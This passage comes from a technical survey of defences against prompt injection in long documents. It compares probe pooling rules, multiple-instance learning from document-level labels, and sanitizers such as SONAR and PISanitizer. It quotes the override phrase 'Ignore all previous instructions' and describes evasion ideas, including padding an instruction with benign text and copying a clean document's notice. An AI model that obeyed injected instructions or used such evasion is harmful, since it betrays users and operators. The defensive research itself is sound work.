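A false positive rate of 1.2% is still high when attacks are rare. Kramár and colleagues also report results from an earlier weighting that penalized misses less, which led to stricter thresholds. Under that weighting, the same design flagged only 0.37% of clean long prompts but missed 10% of the attacks. The attention probe missed 92% of them, again with no false alarms.

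All these figures depend on thresholds chosen on short prompts. The attention probe might catch more long attacks with a lower threshold, and MultiMax might raise fewer false alarms with a higher one. The experiment shows which rules work on long prompts without adjustment, but not how well each could work if its threshold were tuned on them.

Adding up more maxima may explain why the false positive rate rose from 8% to 82% with 20 heads. Chance may also account for part of the increase, because some MultiMax probes varied greatly from one training run to another and the table shows only one selected run for each design.

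The number of long attacks was also fairly small. The paper lists 1,718, but nearly all the miss rates correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231. If the total was 231, the rolling probe missed 7 attacks and the AlphaEvolve design missed 11, a difference too small to rank them. The false positive rates are consistent with the 812 clean long prompts the paper lists.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 designs. The best one takes both the highest and the lowest value of each learned feature across the document, so the search independently produced a version of MultiMax. Kramár and colleagues scored the designs partly on long prompts, so the result is weaker evidence that a design developed without long input can handle it.

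The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of clean prompts, so its failure after training on short prompts was not an inherent limit of attention pooling. But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory. A different team member evaluated this probe, and the test set may have been somewhat different, since the percentages don't match whole numbers of the same 231 attacks and 812 clean prompts. Small differences from the other probes therefore mean little.

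Training on full-length examples should take much less compute for documents of 10,000 tokens than for much longer ones. An operator whose documents are all roughly that long may not need a rule that works at a hundred times the length. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes were among the best on public datasets whose training and test data came from the same source.

The main limit of the experiment is that its probes detect requests for cyberattacks, not injected instructions. In the test, the user made the harmful request and gave the model no competing task. An injected instruction appears alongside a legitimate request from the user and may ask for something harmless in itself, such as a high review score. The activations that reveal a request for a cyberattack may not reveal such an instruction.

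The surrounding text was also program code, which contains fewer commands addressed to a reader than email or manuals do. The published results combine the three placements of the request, so they don't show whether a probe does worse when the request is far from both ends of the prompt.

### When the evidence is spread out

Other comparisons give different rankings, partly because the probes detect different things. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as medical conversations. They tested the mean, the maximum, the last token, softmax pooling, attention pooling and rolling means over 40 tokens. Attention, softmax and the mean did best. The researchers explain that the label often depends on the whole conversation, so a rule that keeps only the highest score discards useful evidence.

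*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reported a similar result for probes that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. Averaging over the answer's tokens was most robust on unfamiliar data. Using a random token was about as robust as using the last one, which suggests the signal was present throughout the answer.

Hallucinations, where a model states something false, are often confined to a few words. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum score detected them better than the mean score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though the average gain was only 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points of AUC. On a separate set of longer answers, the gain was 2.4 points with one model and zero with another.

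An injected instruction is more like a hallucination than a high-stakes conversation, because all the evidence may be in two sentences. This favours a maximum or a short window over the mean, even if the mean ranks highly on another task.

McKenzie and colleagues also found two weaknesses in attention pooling that an attacker could exploit. Adding harmless text could lower the score, as when a prompt asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona before requesting instructions for harassing people. In another prompt, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high score but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", so the total was low. An attacker could surround an instruction with words that attract weight. With a maximum of rolling means, words outside the window could not cancel the evidence inside it, but words mixed into the instruction still could.

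### False alarms from isolated words

He et al. studied the opposite problem, in which a few suspicious words cause a false alarm. Their probes detect requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and ordinary scientific discussions use much of the same vocabulary. Their method averages the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages instead of only the highest.

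On chemical weapons, they compared this rule with two others, using a form of AUC that concentrates on low false positive rates:

| Rule | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling windows with attention | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Windows weighted by their own scores | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Mean of the eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |

The improvement over the second rule is small, and for Llama it is within the variation between training runs. More surprisingly, the design that did best on long Gemini prompts came last on all three models. Conversations in this study averaged about 3,000 tokens, so extreme length was not a factor. The Gemini ranking may not hold for other tasks or for documents of ordinary length.

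A short instruction can supply all eight required windows because the windows overlap. A 30-token instruction fully contains 15 windows of 16 tokens, and the shortest instruction that contains eight full windows has 23 tokens. With only 16 malicious tokens, one window is fully malicious and the others include benign text, which lowers the average.

The overlap also makes the requirement weaker than it sounds. One token with a very high score falls inside 16 windows and raises the average of each, so it alone can produce all eight of the highest windows. In the simple example with scores of +10 and −1, the mean of the eight highest windows would be −0.31, the same as the single highest. A designer who wants evidence from separate places would need non-overlapping windows, but then a single short instruction would not meet the requirement.

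He and colleagues added a training penalty for uneven scores in benign conversations, which raised the results by another 0.5 to 0.7 points. Also applying the penalty to harmful conversations made the results worse, probably because harmful requests can have evidence in several separate places. They acknowledge that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause errors, and they leave prompt injection to future work.

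### Training and using the same rule

A probe trained with one scoring rule may work less well with another, because its weights are fitted to the first. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes to the last token of a text, then used them to score every token and took the maximum. Taking the maximum did worse than scoring only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 10 points of AUC when detecting true statements. The experiment does not show that maxima are worse in general, since the probes were trained only on last tokens.

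In a similar case from the Gemini results, a probe that Kramár and colleagues trained with attention pooling and then switched to MultiMax flagged 44% of clean long prompts, compared with 8% for one that used MultiMax throughout. When a probe is trained with an average, a few benign tokens with high scores do little harm, so training does little to lower them. After the switch to a maximum, any one of them can cause a false alarm. The same mismatch may be one reason for the high false positive rate of the EMA probe, which was also trained with the mean.

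Switching rules after training doesn't always hurt accuracy this much. A 10-head probe trained with rolling windows and used with MultiMax flagged 1.85% of clean long prompts and missed 1.73% of attacks, close to the results without the switch. Weights trained with rolling windows seem to suit a maximum better, perhaps because training already penalized short runs of high scores on benign text.

### Probes for injected instructions

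Existing probes for injected instructions mostly read a single token instead of pooling many scores. PIShield uses the last token of the text. Kale and Vishwanath use the last token before an agent begins its reply, following the method in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). The evidence has to reach the token being read through the language model's attention, so the model in effect does the pooling.

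This may also dilute the signal. PIShield's errors in LongPIBench were misses rather than false alarms, as were the Gemini attention probe's errors on long prompts. Dilution is only one possible explanation.

Kale and Vishwanath tested six open models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. They did not compare pooling rules, and the agents had a context limit of about 32,000 tokens. Their main finding was that a simple classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation's position and length reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. This was possible because injections in the data arrived at predictable points and made the tool outputs longer.

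Probes trained in the usual way had partly learned the same shortcuts. At the default threshold and in familiar applications, they flagged a median of 80% of conversations that matched an attack except that the injection was missing, and 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack. Adding examples of both kinds to the training data and using a slightly different classifier reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the usual probe. Most of that improvement came from the classifier, which caught 91% without the new data.

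The new probe still raised few false alarms in applications absent from training, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of plain-text attacks there. This is a concern because buried instructions often have no special formatting.

A test that compares pooling rules needs clean documents as long as the attacked ones. The maximum score tends to be higher in a longer document, so if the attacked documents are longer, the maximum will appear to detect attacks even when it reflects only length. One way to match the lengths is to replace the instruction with harmless text of the same length.

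None of these studies compares pooling rules on injected instructions in long documents. Some general comparisons use text too short to show much dilution. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), for instance, includes the mean, rolling windows and attention pooling but cuts the input off at 1,536 tokens.

A system that scores every token with a probe should pool only the scores of tokens that came from the document. The user's request is itself an instruction to the model, so a maximum taken over the whole input could raise an alarm on every clean document. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made a similar choice after finding that markers for the start and end of each turn made up 53% of the tokens in one set of training examples. The markers were the same in every example, so they diluted the average without helping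 to distinguish the two classes. With a long document, the markers are a negligible share of the text, but the user's request could still determine the maximum.

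## Training a detector when only whole documents are labelled

A pooling rule also affects what a detector can learn. If the developer knows where the injected text is in each training document, the detector can learn from labelled chunks. But sometimes only the whole document is labelled. For example, a user may report that an assistant misbehaved after reading a 40-page file without knowing which sentence caused it. Training then has to locate the malicious chunk as well as teach the detector to recognize it.

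### Bags and instances

Training a detector with labels only for whole documents is a case of multiple-instance learning (MIL). In MIL, the training data comes in labelled groups, called bags, of unlabelled items, called instances. Here each document is a bag and its chunks are the instances. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), gives the standard assumption: a single positive instance makes the whole bag positive, and a bag without any is negative. If *y(j)* is 1 when chunk *j* is malicious and 0 when it is benign, the document's label is the maximum of all the *y(j)*.

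The idea comes from drug research in the 1990s. A molecule can take several shapes, and it works as a drug if at least one of them binds to the target. Chemists could test the molecule but not each shape separately.

A "clean" label on a 40-chunk document means that all 40 chunks are benign, while an "attacked" label means only that at least one is malicious. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, stress that the two labels are therefore not interchangeable, unlike those in ordinary classification.

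The assumption fails if an attacker spreads an instruction over several chunks that are each harmless alone. Carbonneau's survey describes a similar problem with photographs of beaches. Sand alone may be a desert and water alone may be the sea, so identifying a beach requires both. Overlapping windows prevent a short instruction from being split by accident, but they don't prevent an attacker from splitting it deliberately.

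### Scoring chunks or combining their representations

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish two designs. An instance-level model scores each chunk and then pools the scores, so it shows which chunk caused an alarm. An embedding-level model turns each chunk into a vector, pools the vectors into one for the whole document, and scores that, so it can learn from combinations of chunks as well as individual ones.

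The choice between an instance-level and an embedding-level model matters most when the pooling rule is the mean. Suppose an instance-level model gives the one malicious chunk in a 40-chunk document a probability of 1 and the others 0. The average is only 0.025, so training will push up the scores of the benign chunks too. An embedding-level model averages numbers that have no upper limit, so one chunk can outweigh the rest. If each benign chunk contributes −2, the malicious chunk has to contribute more than 78 to make the total positive. A network can learn to produce a number that large, but the number required grows with the length of the document.

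In one common case, the two designs are equivalent. If the final classifier is linear and the pooling weights *a(j)* add up to 1, then

*v* · [*a(1) h(1)* + … + *a(n) h(n)*] + *b* = *a(1)*[*v* · *h(1)* + *b*] + … + *a(n)*[*v* · *h(n)* + *b*]

where *h(j)* is the representation of chunk *j*. Scoring the average vector gives the same result as averaging the chunk scores before converting them to a probability. The attention model that Ilse and colleagues built has this form, so it is closely related to the attention probes that score tokens.

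### Which chunks the training changes

In each training step, the detector scores every chunk in a document, pools the scores into a document probability *P*, compares *P* with the label, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The gradient determines how much and in which direction each chunk's score moves.

Let *s(j)* be the score of chunk *j* and *p(j)* the corresponding probability. With the usual loss function for classification, the scores move in proportion to these amounts:

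| Rule | Document probability *P* | If the document is attacked | If the document is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | the highest *p(j)* | top chunk: 1 − *P*; others: 0 | top chunk: −*P*; others: 0 |
| Noisy-or | 1 − [1 − *p(1)*] × … × [1 − *p(n)*] | every chunk: *p(j)*(1 − *P*)/*P* | every chunk: −*p(j)* |
| Attention | the probability for *S* = *a(1) s(1)* + … + *a(n) s(n)* | every chunk: *a(j)*(1 − *P*) | every chunk: −*a(j) P* |

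When a document's score is the maximum of its chunk scores, only the top-scoring chunk receives a gradient. An untrained detector scores chunks roughly at random, so the malicious chunk in a 40-chunk document has about a 2.5% chance of scoring highest. If a benign chunk scores highest instead, training raises that chunk's score and does not directly raise the malicious chunk's score.

Clean documents can correct this mistake if they contain similar benign text, because that text will score high there too and training will lower its score. But suppose all the attacked documents came from one supplier whose letterhead appears in none of the clean ones. The letterhead can remain the highest-scoring text until *P* is close to 1, when the gradient almost disappears. The detector can then fit its training data perfectly without learning anything about the instruction.

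Noisy-or treats the chunks as independent and calculates the probability *P* that at least one is malicious. Suppose one chunk has a probability of 0.3 and the other 39 have 0.02 each, so *P* is 0.68. If the document is labelled malicious, training raises the top chunk's score by 0.14 units and each of the others by 0.009. A malicious chunk with a low score is therefore still raised a little. But the 39 lower chunks together are raised by 0.36 units, more than twice as much as the top one, and training on clean documents has to reverse the increases for benign text. Noisy-or also has the same length problem as flagging a document for any one chunk, because *P* rises with the number of chunks even when all of them are benign.

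Attention starts with roughly equal weights, so the malicious chunk receives about a fortieth of the gradient in every attacked document. Training raises the score of ordinary text in attacked documents and lowers it in clean ones, so these changes largely cancel out, but it only raises the score of the malicious instruction.

Training also changes the weights. In an attacked document, the number that determines a chunk's weight moves by *a(j)*[*s(j)* − *S*](1 − *P*), so chunks with above-average scores gain weight and receive more of the later gradients. This speeds up learning if the chunk containing the instruction scores higher than the benign chunks, but reinforces the mistake if a benign chunk scores higher.

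Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, studied this feedback in models that locate mistakes in step-by-step mathematical solutions. Their pooling rule calculates each step's weight from its probability. They showed that the feedback raises the scores of steps that are already ahead and can lower the scores of the others, including the step that contains the mistake. When they treated the weights as fixed during each update, the average score for locating the first mistake rose from 62.5 to 64.3 out of 100.

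### Bag size and the number of training bags

Ilse and colleagues calculate the attention weight of instance *k* as

*a(k)* = exp[*w* · tanh(*V h(k)*)] / {exp[*w* · tanh(*V h(1)*)] + … + exp[*w* · tanh(*V h(n)*)]}

The matrix *V* and the vector *w* are learned, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The bag's representation is the weighted average of its instances' representations. A second version, gated attention, also multiplies each tanh output by a learned factor between 0 and 1.

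They tested the method on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a 9, which is easy to confuse with a 4 or a 7. They varied the average bag size and the number of training bags and measured AUC on 1,000 other bags:

| Model | 10 images, 50 bags | 10 images, 500 bags | 100 images, 50 bags | 100 images, 500 bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-level, maximum | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
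| Instance-level, mean | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Embedding-level, maximum | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Embedding-level, mean | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Attention's main advantage was needing less training data. With 50 training bags, the instance-level maximum was barely better than chance, as one might expect if it often raised the wrong image's score. It matched attention with 200 bags of about 10 images each, but the instance-level mean still trailed attention with 500.

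Larger bags made the task easier. Ilse and colleagues explain that a larger negative bag supplies more examples that are certain to be negative. But the number of positive images also grew with bag size. Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* that about 10% of the images in the positive bags were 9s, so a bag of 100 had about ten. This experiment doesn't test dilution, because a longer document with one injected instruction has more benign text but no more malicious text.

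### When few instances are positive

The witness rate is the share of instances in a positive bag that are positive. If a 10,000-token document has one malicious chunk of 256 tokens, its witness rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. With 128-token chunks, it is about 1.3%. If each token is an instance, a 30-token instruction gives a witness rate of 0.3%. With smaller chunks, the instruction takes up more of its own chunk but is harder to find when only the document is labelled.

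Gildenblat and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with exactly one 9 in each positive bag of 100 images. They also introduced certainty pooling, a new rule for scoring a bag. The network scores each image several times with random parts of the network switched off, and the rule treats scores that vary less as more certain. It multiplies each image's score by its certainty, then gives the bag the score of the image with the highest product.

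At the original 10% witness rate, both attention and certainty pooling reached an AUC of nearly 1 with 200 training bags. At 1%, both methods usually failed to produce a good model with 50 to 150 bags. Certainty pooling did better with 200 to 300, and attention was equal or slightly better with 350 to 500. These results somewhat overstate how well both methods perform, because each is the average of the best 10 of 20 training runs. A developer with 100 reported documents and a witness rate near 1% would have little reason to expect a good detector.

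The second test used microscope slides of lymph nodes, divided into about 4 million small images. Most cancerous slides in the test set had a witness rate below 1%. Certainty pooling had the highest AUC at every training set size, from half of the 270 available slides to all of them.

The researchers trained on 128 random images from each slide at a time. This reduces computation, but a sample labelled positive may contain no cancer. If 0.5% of a slide's images show cancer, about half of such samples contain none. The problem could be worse with documents. If one chunk of a 400-chunk document is malicious, a random sample of 128 chunks would miss it 68% of the time, and training on that sample would raise the scores of benign text. A developer who can't process all the chunks at once could instead score them all first and train on the highest-scoring ones, but this may leave out a malicious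 instruction that still has a low score.

A much simpler method is to give every chunk its document's label and train an ordinary classifier. With a witness rate of 2.5%, 97.5% of the "malicious" labels are wrong, but the method can still work. If half the documents are attacked and each document has 40 chunks, a typical benign chunk comes from an attacked document 39 times out of 79, so an ideal classifier would give it a probability of 49%. It would give an injected instruction, which appears only in attacked documents, a probability of 100%. The wrong labels add a lot of noise but don't change the ranking. The survey by Carbonneau and colleagues cites a comparison in which ordinary supervised methods were often the most competitive on MIL problems, so this is a sensible method to try first.

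### Later findings about attention

Attention became the most widely used deep MIL method, but later studies found problems with it. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning* on bags of 400 digits. In the positive bags, about 10% of the digits were 9s. Attention classified 99.6% of bags correctly, compared with 80.4% for the instance-level maximum. But it was worse than the maximum at identifying the positive instances in two of the three datasets, because most of the weight went to a few obvious instances. If a document contains both a crude injection and a subtle one, the attention weights might reveal only the crude one.

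Jia and colleagues note that attention weights need not follow the "at least one" rule. An attention model can give a benign chunk a high weight, or use a chunk as evidence that the document is clean. They also cite a proof that attention pooling is not guaranteed in general to learn to classify individual instances.

The maximum follows the rule exactly, but it failed in the experiments for a different reason. Each instance was the solution up to a given step, so the last instance contained all of it. The model learned to give a high probability only to the last instance, and its ability to locate mistakes first improved and then collapsed.

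The same could happen with an activation probe trained with only document labels. The probe could learn to rely only on the last token, whose activation can reflect the whole document, and it would then not show where the instruction is. A detector that processes each chunk separately doesn't have this problem.

Jia and colleagues preferred a rule that weights each item in proportion to exp(*p*/α), where *p* is the item's probability. The rule behaves like the maximum when α is small and like the mean when α is large. In a comparison using human-labelled solutions, α = 0.2 worked better than attention and the other pooling rules they tested, and nearly as well as training with a label for every step.

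This setting may not suit long documents. If one chunk has a probability of 1 and the others 0, the document's probability is 0.79 with 40 chunks but only 0.27 with 400. Jia and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments, which would give 0.07 with 40 chunks. They acknowledge that their bags usually had fewer than a few dozen instances and that the rule may not work on much larger ones. Their witness rates could also be high, because every instance after the first mistake counts as positive.

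### When benign text counts as evidence of safety

Raff and Holt designed a test for models that break the "at least one" rule. Each instance was a list of 16 numbers. In the training data, every negative bag contained an obvious marker that never appeared in a positive bag. A model could learn to recognize the positive instances, or it could take a shortcut and call a bag positive whenever the marker was missing. In the test data, they put the marker in the positive bags instead, which should make no difference to a model that follows the rule.

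| Model | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (instance-level maximum) | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Pooling from Ilse and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| MI-Net (embedding-level) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Transformer model | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Graph network | 1.000 | 0.000 |

An AUC of 0 means the model ranked every positive bag below every negative one. The four models that failed had learned the shortcut perfectly, and nothing in their training results showed this.

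A similar shortcut could easily appear in data for an injection detector. Suppose the clean documents come from a company's archive and carry its confidentiality notice, while the attacked ones come from the web. A detector may learn that the notice means a document is safe, and an attacker can then evade it by copying the notice. For example, if an injected instruction scores 10 and gets 80% of the attention weight, and the rest of the document averages −1, the pooled score is 7.8. If the attacker adds a notice that scores −20 and gets as much weight as the instruction, the pooled score falls to about −4.6, and a detector with a threshold of 0 misses the unchanged instruction.

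With an instance-level maximum, adding a chunk either raises the document's score or leaves it the same. Noisy-or has the same property, since an extra chunk can't reduce the probability that at least one is malicious. But this holds only if each chunk's score depends on that chunk alone. Padding inside a chunk can still lower its score, and so can padding earlier in the document if the detector is an activation probe.

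The guarantee that prevents an attacker from faking evidence of safety also prevents the detector from using genuine evidence from neighbouring chunks, which causes more false alarms on hard negatives.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a model follows the MIL assumption, because one older method that deliberately ignores it also passed. In another test, where a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of item, mi-Net failed completely but the pooling from Ilse and colleagues succeeded. Taking the maximum is therefore a poor choice for attacks that become malicious only when separate pieces are combined.

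### Spam padded with innocent words

Spam filtering had a similar problem years before prompt injection. In a "good word" attack, the spammer adds words common in legitimate email to outweigh the suspicious ones. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, treated each email as a bag of instances and trained a classifier with the noisy-or formula. They divided 36,674 emails into 11 periods, trained each filter on one period and tested it on the next. They then added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test data.

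They tried four ways of splitting an email. One cut it into two halves. Another sorted its words into three groups according to whether they were more typical of spam, of legitimate email, or neither. The other two compared the whole email with an average spam message and an average legitimate one. The table shows recall at a threshold where 90% of the flagged emails were spam:

| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
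|---|---|---|
| MIL, words sorted into groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| MIL, two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| MIL, projection onto averages | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| MIL, subtraction of averages | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Only half of the spam contained added words, so a recall of 50% suggests that the filter missed nearly all of the altered messages. Sorting the words worked because the good words went into their own group and left the suspicious group unchanged. When Jorgensen and colleagues used the same MIL classifier without splitting the emails, it did about as badly as ordinary logistic regression. The protection therefore depended on separating the added words from the spam.

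With no attack, sorting gave an AUC of 0.946, compared with 0.981 for logistic regression. Even a small drop in AUC can matter when a detector must have a very low false positive rate. Sorting single words also destroys their order, and an injection detector needs that order to tell a command from a description.

Splitting by position is closer to what detectors do with long documents, but it helped less here, partly because each half was large enough for the padding to outweigh the spam. When the researchers scattered good words throughout the message instead of adding them at the end, recall fell further, from 67% to 51%. Short chunks would protect against added paragraphs better than half an email does, but not against words mixed into the instruction itself. Mixing in words could make the instruction less effective, though a language model may still follow it.

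Training on padded spam also helped logistic regression, which recovered much of its lost recall after Jorgensen and colleagues added 10 good words to half of the training spam. But the test used the same list of good words, and when 30 or more were added to the training spam, the filters began to treat good words as a sign of spam. An injection detector trained on padded attacks could learn the same kind of shortcut unless the clean documents contain the same padding.

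### When document labels are worth using

The case for using MIL to detect injected instructions rests on these results from images, spam and mathematical reasoning. They support its use when the instruction's position is unknown, but most developers know the position because they usually make training data by inserting attacks into clean documents, and their software can record exactly where each one goes.

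A developer who knows where the instruction is can label a chunk malicious if it contains the whole instruction and benign if it contains none of it. Chunks that contain only part of it are ambiguous, so it is reasonable to leave them out or label them malicious only if the part is still recognizably an instruction. Every other chunk then has a correct label, and training doesn't depend on guessing which chunk contains the instruction. BrowseSafe++ used this kind of knowledge to train its detector on the section of each page around the injection.

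Discarding exact labels generally lowers accuracy somewhat. Jia and colleagues compared training with a label for every step against training with a single label per solution, on reasoning problems from 14 fields, including law and physics. The model trained on step labels scored 49.5 for locating the first mistake, and the other scored 46.0. The gap was small, but the second model's only advantage was cheaper labels, and that advantage disappears for inserted attacks, whose exact labels require no extra annotation.

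Document labels are useful when they come from incident reports or user complaints, which can include real attacks that look nothing like the ones developers write. With only a hundred or so reports, it is probably better to have someone find the instruction in each document. That would take about 17 hours at ten minutes per document, and the digit experiments suggest that MIL may not work with so few examples. MIL makes more sense with thousands of reports, or when privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the documents.

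Some documents labelled clean will contain attacks that nobody noticed. Jia and colleagues simulated this error by replacing 20% of their correct solutions with flawed ones while keeping the "correct" label. The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Since far fewer than 20% of ordinary documents contain an injected instruction, unnoticed attacks are probably not a serious problem for training.

The opposite error, labelling a document as attacked when it contains no malicious instruction, may do more harm. It can happen when a user blames a document for the assistant's own mistake. Training on the maximum chunk score would then raise the score of whichever benign chunk ranked highest. The experiment with flawed solutions didn't test this kind of error. A developer could reduce the risk by using only reports in which the assistant did something the user hadn't asked for, such as sending a message.

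A developer could also combine the two kinds of label by first training a chunk detector on inserted attacks with known positions, then continuing to train it on reported documents using the maximum chunk score. The detector would already recognize many instructions, so its top chunk in a reported document would be the right one far more often than the 2.5% expected by chance. Mixing the inserted attacks into the second stage would help prevent the detector from coming to rely on letterheads and other accidental differences. To check for this, the developer can add typical text from clean documents to attacked ones and see whether the attacked documents' scores fall.

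## Locating the instruction and removing it

If a detector only flags whole documents, the application must either discard a flagged document or let the model read the attack. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50-page financial report with one injected sentence. Discarding the report stops the attack but leaves the user without it. If the application can find and delete the injected sentence, the user keeps almost the whole report.

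Removing flagged sentences instead of blocking the whole document also lets an operator tolerate more false alarms. Suppose a detector judges each of the 400 sentences in a clean 10,000-token paper separately and wrongly flags 1% of them. If the errors are independent, it flags at least one sentence in 98% of such papers, so an application that blocked flagged papers would be useless. An application that deletes only the flagged sentences loses about four per paper, or 1% of the text. The operator can therefore set a lower threshold, which catches more instructions.

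However, those four sentences are not a random sample, because many are likely to be commands meant for people, which the user may need. Removal can also fail by deleting only part of a malicious instruction and leaving enough for the model to follow. An evaluation therefore has to report both the attack success rate (ASR) after removal and utility, meaning how well the model does the user's task on both clean and attacked documents.

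### Deleting flagged sentences

The simplest method runs a detector on each sentence and deletes the ones it flags. Chen and colleagues compared this with training a model to copy out the injected text and then having a program delete the longest stretch of text that appears in both the copy and the document. Deleting flagged sentences worked better overall. The copying model did better when the instruction was at the end of the document, where attacks were also most effective.

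Datta and colleagues' method, SONAR, needs no examples of attacks. It uses a small model that estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each sentence *S* in the document and the user's instruction *I*, SONAR computes two numbers:

*a* = P(*I* implies *S*) − P(*I* contradicts *S*)

*c* = P(*S* contradicts *I*)

"Ignore all previous instructions" contradicts a request for a summary, so it should have a low *a* and a high *c*. A sentence about a company's revenue should have values near zero for both. SONAR marks sentences whose combined score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average, as well as any sentence that reads like a command. It then deletes the marked sentences, along with neighbours that conflict with the user's request or are closely connected to a marked sentence.

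When Datta and colleagues removed only the marked sentences, attacks that told the model to disregard its instructions succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the full method, which also removes the neighbouring sentences.

SONAR always deletes at least one sentence, even from a clean document. On clean texts averaging only 2.2 sentences, this lowered utility by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. A long document would lose a smaller share of its text to this rule but could lose far more to SONAR's other deletion rules. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 7% of sentences exceed the limit and are marked, or 27 in a clean document of 400 sentences. The published pseudocode then deletes everything between the first marked sentence and the last, which would be more than 90% of the document if the 27 were scattered at random. Datta and colleagues report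 no results on documents that long, and the method would probably need changes to handle them.

A language model can also rewrite the text instead of deleting parts of it. *CausalArmor* (2026) gives a model the user's request and the output of a software tool, and tells it to remove any instructions and keep only the facts relevant to the request. However, the rewriting model may itself follow the injected instruction. When Datta and colleagues tested a defence that paraphrases the text first, the paraphrasing model carried out the injected task in 82.7% of cases. The final answers looked safe only because the paraphrasing model had already carried out the instruction. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) adds that cleaning text can take a lot of computation and damage its meaning.

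### Finding text that a model tries to obey

PISanitizer, which Geng and colleagues published in November 2025, was designed for long documents and needs no separate detector. It deliberately tells a model to follow any instruction in the document, then deletes the text that most influenced the model's response. It works as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, receives the document with an instruction to do anything the text tells it to do. It generates a single token.
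2. PISanitizer reads the attention weights from that token back to every token in the document. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads with their own weights. PISanitizer averages the weights over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest of the layer averages.
3. It smooths these values along the document, using a window of nine tokens.
4. It finds the peaks and merges those less than 10 tokens apart into groups.
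5. It takes the group with the highest attention value and deletes all of it if that value is above 0.01. Otherwise, it deletes nothing.
6. It repeats the process until there is nothing left to delete, up to five times, because an attacker may have planted several instructions.

The score of token *k* before smoothing is therefore

*s(k)* = the maximum over layers *l* of [*a(l, 1, k)* + … + *a(l, H, k)*] / *H*

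where *a(l, h, k)* is the attention weight on the token from head *h* in layer *l*, and *H* is the number of heads per layer. The model that does the user's task, which can be a different one, then receives the cleaned document.

Geng and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for the attacker, because an instruction strong enough to control the main model should also attract attention when a model processes the text as instructions to follow, which makes it easier to find.

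The special instruction in the first step matters because attention also goes to useful text. When Geng and colleagues used the user's own question instead, utility on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42, since the sentences that answered the question attracted attention and PISanitizer deleted them. Grouping matters too, as a comparison on HotpotQA shows. This task asks questions that require combining several documents:

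| What PISanitizer deletes | Utility, clean | Utility, attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens above 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 2% |
| Single tokens above 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 11% |
| Single tokens above 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 16% |
| The strongest group, if above 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1% |

When tokens are judged one at a time, a low threshold deletes useful words and a high one leaves too much of the instruction behind. Grouping neighboring tokens avoids most of this trade-off because an injected instruction is usually one continuous stretch, while high-attention tokens in clean text are more scattered. Averaging probe scores over a short window works for the same reason.

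The main test used the same six LongBench tasks on which Geng and colleagues tested detectors, with 100 documents per task. This table shows the results for the combined attack, the one with stock phrases:

| Task | ASR, undefended | ASR, PISanitizer | Utility, clean | Utility, attacked and undefended | Utility, attacked with PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paper | 92% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
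| HotpotQA | 66% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Government reports | 97% | 0% | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| News summaries | 91% | 0% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Code completion | 73% | 0% | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Finding a passage | 27% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

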